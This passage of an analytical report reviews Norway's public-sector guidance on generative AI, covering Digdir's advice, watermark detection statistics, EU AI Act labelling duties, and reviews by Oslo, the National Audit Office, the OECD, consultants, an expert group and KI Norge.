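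A watermark is a hidden pattern that the generator adds as it produces the content. In *Usynlig mønster skal avsløre KI-tekst* (Resvoll, 2026), Liv Dingsør, head of the organisation Digital Norway, explains that the pattern in text lies in the choice of words, not in hidden characters.

Digdir cited a well-known method from the University of Maryland, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before choosing each word, the model uses the previous word to divide its vocabulary into two lists, and then slightly raises the probability of the words on one of them. A reader notices nothing, but a program that knows the rule can count the favoured words. If the lists are the same size, ordinary text of T words should contain about T/2 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √T/2. For a text with G favoured words, the test score is:

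z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2)

Suppose 70% of the words are favoured. In a text of 200 words, that is 140 instead of the expected 100, which gives a score of about 5.7. The probability of this happening by chance is less than one in ten million. In a text of 50 words, the same share gives a score of only 2.8, and about one in 300 human-written texts would score at least as high. The method is therefore much weaker for short messages, and it weakens further when a caseworker rewrites half the sentences.

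Digdir mainly objected that watermarking works only if all suppliers build it in. It asked how anyone could enforce this, especially for open-source models, which people can run and change themselves.

#### What Article 50 adds

The EU has since answered part of that question in Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. In *Plikten i AI Act til å merke kunstig generert innhold* (2026), the Norwegian lawyers Vanebo and Jøsendal write that breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. They expected the duty to apply from 2 December 2026 because of the EU's postponements. They also report that, according to the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, no single technique yet met all the Act's quality requirements, so providers would normally have to combine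 several.

A Norwegian public body will usually be a deployer, which has a separate duty under Article 50(4) to label deepfakes and some published text. But the European Commission also counts an authority as a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. A public body that builds its own text generator on an open model could therefore have to mark the output too.

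The Commission's broad definition of a deepfake includes images of people or places that do not exist, as long as they plausibly could and the image would falsely appear authentic. This fits well with Digdir's emphasis on realistic images. An invented but lifelike street scene might need a label, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. The label must be visible to people, so a public body cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark.

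The forum user also asked whether a text from Google Translate needed a label, but Digdir did not answer that part. According to Vanebo and Jøsendal, the Commission's May draft required providers to mark AI translations. The final version of July 2026 exempted translations but still required marking for summaries and substantial rewriting. The exemption covers only the provider's hidden mark. A public body that publishes a translation on a matter of public interest should have someone review the text, or it may have to label it.

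### Advice that has aged

The advice on looking up facts is the most outdated. Many tools now search the web, so they can find information published after their training and link to their sources. An answer can still rely on a poor source or misrepresent a good one, so an employee who uses it should open the link and check that the source supports it. Digdir (2025) has developed and piloted Kunnskapsassistenten, a generative AI assistant for knowledge work in the public sector.

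The distinction between coding tools that read continuously and chatbots that wait for a prompt has also become less useful, because an AI agent may open files and run commands on its own after a single instruction. Developers therefore need to keep secret keys out of their prompts and also store them where the agent cannot read them.

Agents pose a more general problem for advice that relies on the sender to check the text. If an agent can rewrite the housing letter and send it, the caseworker may not see the mistake until the applicant calls. A public body would have to require approval before the agent sends anything. Article 50 is of limited help because the European Commission applies the marking duty to text and images that an agent produces for people, but not to actions such as a web request.

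Other guides differ on whether to cover agents. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, covers agents that act within a limited area in its guide to generative AI. NTNU's *AI Guide Ready for Use* (2025) describes an expert guide for Norwegian organisations that covers only AI assistants. Jon Atle Gulla, the professor who presented the expert guide, said that people with expertise in more complex systems do not need a guide. That view was reasonable when only specialists built agents, but it fits poorly with office tools that let any caseworker start one.

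## How public bodies, auditors and commentators responded

### How Oslo adapted the advice

Oslo adapted Digdir's text, as Osberg had recommended. In October 2023, four months after the forum draft, the city government's finance department issued a guide to AI for municipal employees. Oslo kommune (2023) based its rules for generative AI on Digdir's, the European Commission's rules for its own staff and Harvard's rules for its students. The city needed guidance quickly because any employee could open a ChatGPT account, and its ICT regulations, which dated from 2010, did not cover generative AI.

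Oslo turned the advice into a list of things staff should never do and a list of things they should always do. It was stricter than Digdir on personal data. Digdir allowed employees to enter personal data if their public body had a sufficient legal basis, but Oslo recommended waiting because it was unsure whether anyone could comply with privacy law when using the tools of the time. It told agencies that wanted to go ahead to expect a lot of legal work and required their management to make the decision. Oslo's rule is probably better for caseworkers, who can seldom judge whether the municipality has a legal basis.

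Oslo also tells staff to label everything they make with generative AI, including text, though Digdir never had a general rule on labelling text. Oslo kept this rule when it revised its guide in July 2024, probably before Digdir dropped its advice on labelling code. Read literally, Oslo's rule covers internal emails drafted with a chatbot's help, and few employees are likely to label those.

The city made two sensible additions in its July 2024 revision. It said staff should follow its visual style and can use its image bank, which reduces the need for AI images. It also explained that its rules are general and that any AI service it officially adopts will have its own specific rules.

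Like Digdir's advice, Oslo's rules are voluntary, and they apply only in city agencies that adopt them. The city clearly found Digdir's text useful, but it is unknown how many agencies have adopted the rules or how closely their employees follow them.

### The National Audit Office's criticism

The most thorough outside review was the National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government*, published in September 2024. The auditors mapped the use of AI in about 200 state agencies and state-owned companies, nearly all of those outside defence and the ministries. They also surveyed 143 contact people in agencies with AI experience, of whom 78% replied, and studied four projects in detail, at the Tax Administration, the Labour Inspection Authority, the Public Service Pension Fund and St. Olav's Hospital.

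Fewer than half of the agencies had any experience with AI, even though the auditors used a broad definition that included simple software bots. About 40% of survey respondents found it difficult to safeguard privacy when developing AI. Many agencies were unsure what counted as an adequate legal basis. Even agencies with a clear legal basis had to assess in each project whether the new use was compatible with the purpose for which they had collected the data, and whether it was necessary and proportionate. Skate's working group had raised much the same problem in spring 2023.

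Agencies did more to protect privacy and security than to ensure equal treatment. None of the four project teams had analysed whether its system worked equally well for different groups. They assumed it did because the system made the same calculations for everyone and a person always made the final decision. The auditors pointed out that a system can discriminate even when it only supports a decision. For example, if a model that selects tax returns for inspection overestimates the risk of errors among people with several part-time jobs, an inspector may judge each return fairly but will still inspect this group too often.

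The auditors thought Digdir's guide gave too little concrete guidance on following the ethical principles in practice. They described it as general, with links to more detailed material from bodies such as Datatilsynet where this existed. For example, they said agencies had no common method for detecting bias. The team on one of the four projects wanted shared templates for developing AI that would also make clear what an agency did not need to do or document. The team thought this could help small and medium-sized agencies in particular.

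The National Audit Office of Norway called the situation "unsatisfactory", the mildest of its three grades of criticism. It directed the criticism at the digitalisation ministry, which coordinates the government's work on AI, not at Digdir. It recommended that the ministry help clarify the law, promote a common interpretation of it, and provide guidance on applying the ethical principles.

In interviews with the auditors, the ministry stressed that each sector is responsible for its own use of AI. By spring 2024 it had come to see competence and guidance as shared needs, but it was unsure how far to get involved in particular sectors. The auditors said these issues had been central for years. The minister responded formally on 7 August 2024, and the audit office had no further comments.

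#### How much the audit says about the guide

The criticism of the guide is fair, but the agencies had started the audited projects without it. The audit covers 2018 to 2023, and its count of AI systems stops in spring 2023, before Digdir had posted even its forum draft. The agencies' shortcomings therefore show that they needed help, not that Digdir's help had failed.

A common method for detecting bias would also have been hard to write, because the right test depends on what the system does. An agency may also need sensitive personal data to find out whether a system treats ethnic minorities worse, for example, and the auditors themselves noted that it was unclear what personal data such testing required.

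The audit also leaves out off-the-shelf tools such as ChatGPT, unless an agency had adapted them or built them into another system. Much of Digdir's advice on text, images and code covers employees' use of these tools. The audit is good evidence that developers wanted more concrete help, but it cannot show whether the generative AI advice worked.

### The OECD's review

*Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, a chapter in the OECD's 2024 review of Norway, is more positive. It presents the guide as a way "to provide concrete and actionable advice", which is almost the opposite of how the auditors described it. The OECD did not examine the advice in detail, so it may only have been describing Digdir's aim.

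Its scores come closer to the auditors' view:

| Type of guidance or oversight | Norway | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural guidance, such as guidelines and codes of conduct | 100% | 55% |
| Educational guidance, such as training | 100% | 42% |
| Technical guidance, such as toolkits and technical standards | 0% | 39% |
| Reporting frameworks, such as algorithmic impact assessments | 0% | 15% |

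By these scores, Norway had plenty of guidelines but lacked tools for putting them into practice. However, Norway gets either 100% or 0% on every item, so the scores probably show whether a type of guidance exists, not how good it is. They also come from a 2023 index, and the data may be older than Digdir's guide.

The OECD recommended that the government formalise its guidance in line with the EU AI Act, to make public-sector algorithms more transparent and easier to explain. It also suggested a public register of algorithms, like the one in the Netherlands. Digdir and the research consortium NORA had already made an overview of 178 public-sector AI projects, but it didn't include the status of 139 of them.

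Formal guidance would carry more authority than an open beta, and public bodies might be more willing to rely on it, but it would be harder to revise. Formal status also would not make the advice more concrete, so an agency that does not know how to test for bias would still need a method.

### Generative AI in state bodies

Better evidence on generative AI came in June 2025 from *Generativ KI i statlige virksomheter*, a study of how state bodies used the technology. The digitalisation ministry commissioned it from Rambøll Management Consulting and Comte Bureau, which interviewed about 40 people at ten state bodies, held two workshops and drew on existing surveys. The firms chose the ten bodies mainly for their motivation to take part, so these bodies are probably keener on AI than most.

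In a survey from summer 2024, 71% of HR heads said their organisation had started using generative AI. That autumn, only two in ten state employees said they used it to some or a large extent in their jobs. Both figures can be accurate, because an organisation has started using generative AI even if only a dozen employees are testing Copilot. Many bodies had limited their tools to such test groups. Other employees often had only open tools such as ChatGPT, with stricter rules on what they could enter. Some of the low use may therefore be due to employees following cautious guidelines.

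Only 43% of the HR heads said their organisation had its own guidelines for generative AI. The share was 25% among bodies with fewer than 50 full-time positions and 58% among those with 300 to 999. Small bodies should benefit most from ready-made national advice, since they have few lawyers to write their own.

#### What they thought of the guidance

Several interviewees wanted clearer direction from the central authorities, and often described the existing guidelines as too general. Some wanted Digdir to do more to coordinate the work and share knowledge and good practice. One complained that everybody was writing their own guidelines separately, and thought this should be a shared service. Digdir wrote its guide partly to prevent this duplication. But Rambøll Management Consulting and Comte Bureau did not single out Digdir's guide, so the complaint may be as much about other guidelines.

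More guidance might not have removed the main obstacle either. In a separate survey with 60 state respondents, 55% reported legal problems as a large or very large barrier to using AI, while 23% reported a lack of guidance or support from central authorities. The two barriers overlap because good guidance can settle some legal questions, but it cannot give a public body a legal basis it lacks.

The bodies that had come furthest used general guidelines as a starting point for their own assessments, much as Osberg had intended, rather than waiting for complete answers. One had written AI policies into its quality system and required a documented analysis before anyone introduced a tool. Another had set up an ethics workshop to discuss possible scenarios. General advice seems to work reasonably well for an organisation with staff who can build on it.

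Several interviewees brought up Tromsø municipality, which had used a generative AI tool for a report on its school structure. The report contained serious errors, and the municipality refused to release the questions it had put to the tool. The minister praised Tromsø for using AI, while the person responsible left their post. Interviewees said this left them uncertain about how to assess risk. Digdir had already told employees to check their texts, but this advice could help only if employees had time to follow it and did so.

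The two firms mostly recommended that the ministry help state bodies share experience and give them material for discussion. They did not ask for another set of detailed rules. They advised employers to discuss how much risk to accept in different areas, which would at least have helped the interviewees who were unsure what to learn from Tromsø.

### The expert group's guide to AI assistants

The government produced a more concrete guide that same month. In March 2025 Karianne Tung, then the minister, had appointed a group of 14 experts from companies, municipalities, universities, employers and unions to write a practical "recipe" for using AI assistants. According to the group's mandate, many of the existing guides were general. A Digdir adviser was part of the group's secretariat.

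*KI-assistenter i arbeidslivet*, by Ekspertgruppen for ansvarlig innføring og bruk av KI-assistenter, distinguishes three levels of AI assistant. An open assistant is a publicly available service such as ChatGPT. An integrated assistant runs inside the organisation's own IT environment, sometimes with access to its files. A custom assistant is one the organisation has adapted to a particular task or set of documents. The group advises choosing the lowest level that meets the need, because costs and legal requirements increase with each level.

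It then suggests which data each level can handle:

| Data | Example | Suitable assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Public datasets | All three |
| Covered by others' rights | Purchased reports | Integrated or custom |
| Internal | Routines and templates | Integrated or custom |
| Personal or confidential | HR information | Custom |
| Strictly confidential or classified | Security-graded documents | Custom, with special permission and strong security |

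The table is much easier to use than Digdir's 2023 rule on prompts, which left each body to work out when an exception applied, but it does not fit Microsoft 365 Copilot well. The group classes Copilot as an integrated assistant, but the emails it searches nearly always contain personal data, which according to the table calls for a custom assistant. A municipality that followed the table strictly would have to keep Copilot away from its email, which the group can hardly have intended. The group offers the table only as an example, and Datatilsynet's method of assessing one task at a time is safer here.

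The guide ends with a checklist of more than 30 questions, such as who owns the tool, where its data comes from and what to do if something goes wrong. The group explains why each question matters and how to answer it. A second table shows how important the question is at each level, so that a small office trying out a simple chatbot can skip much of the list. Elsewhere the group gives example targets, such as pilot users finding 90% of the answers useful and critical errors staying at or below 1%.

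The guide is mainly about assistants, but the group also gives some help with agents. The checklist covers whether the tool should only answer or also carry out actions, and how much autonomy it should have. For a first phase, the group suggests that the assistant write a draft and a person press "Send".

The guide fills part of the gap the auditors found. A municipality that wants to buy an assistant now has a procedure and examples from Halden and Kristiansund. Halden gave all its employees a chat tool inside the municipality's own infrastructure, and Kristiansund was piloting an assistant that draws on its own decisions and case documents.

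On bias, however, the checklist only tells organisations to test scenarios that could lead to discrimination, and to plan and document the testing. They still have to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable. The auditors had found no common method for making these decisions, and an agency building its own model to select tax returns would need one more than it would need advice on choosing a chatbot.

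### What KI Norge should deliver

By autumn 2026 the discussion had moved from Digdir's guide to KI Norge. Ruud, chief executive of PowerAI, understood what the proposed NOK 45.1 million for 2027 was for but found it harder to see what KI Norge would improve in Norway by spending it.

Ruud's first example was a new partnership with Digital Norway, which will let KI Norge use its course platform. The first product is a short guide for organisations buying AI. Ruud thought the partnership sounded sensible but doubted that reaching more people with guidance would achieve much.

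The more important question concerned NOK 30 million for AI safety work. KI Norge is to evaluate models and advise on their risks and their suitability for different purposes, partly using methods and tests from abroad. Ruud considered this a lot to ask of a small organisation, and illustrated the difficulty with the example of a municipality choosing a model to answer residents' questions. One model writes clear answers but sometimes overlooks an exception in the local rules, while another is more cautious and passes more questions to a caseworker. The manager of the telephone queue may prefer the first model, but the person who has to deal with the consequences of wrong answers may prefer the second.

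This is a good objection to a simple national ranking of models but a weaker one to testing them, because both managers would benefit from knowing how often the first model misses an exception. Ruud accepted this and suggested that one thorough investigation of a weakness could save twenty municipalities from each doing the same work. KI Norge could then check whether its advice reached the municipalities before they bought anything, and whether any of them changed their demands to suppliers.

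Ruud also asked whether the minister would count it as a success if KI Norge's advice led ten municipalities to decide against a purchase. KI Norge has to both help more organisations use AI and assess the risks, so a target based only on adoption would make good warnings look like failures. The question is fair, although Ruud may have a commercial interest in how the state advises on AI products.

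Sommerfeldt (2026) was more patient in *KI i offentlig sektor 2026*. Sommerfeldt works at the IT consultancy Bouvet and had heard KI Norge's director speak at a conference on AI in the public sector. Sommerfeldt wrote in October that KI Norge was still taking shape and that its future guidance was something to look forward to. That is reasonable, since the unit was only four months old. However, Ruud's criticism does not depend on early results, because the government can explain its goals before KI Norge has achieved them.

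Sommerfeldt was especially curious about whether organisations would use the sandbox. The auditors' findings on Datatilsynet's older sandbox give some reason for doubt. Only five central government projects had taken part since 2020, and the auditors saw little sign that these had helped others introduce AI faster. One participant never got an answer to the question its project was meant to clarify. For its own sandbox to do better, KI Norge will need to publish answers that other bodies can reuse.

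Sommerfeldt also got the impression from the conference that the successful organisations had what any digital project needs, including skilled staff, political support and well-organised data, and that those that could afford to invest in digitalisation would also succeed with AI. If so, guidance alone will do little for a poor municipality with disorderly records. Shared testing could help more, since the municipality could use the results without paying for its own experts. KI Norge would have to publish its methods along with the results so that the municipality could judge whether the test resembled its own use.
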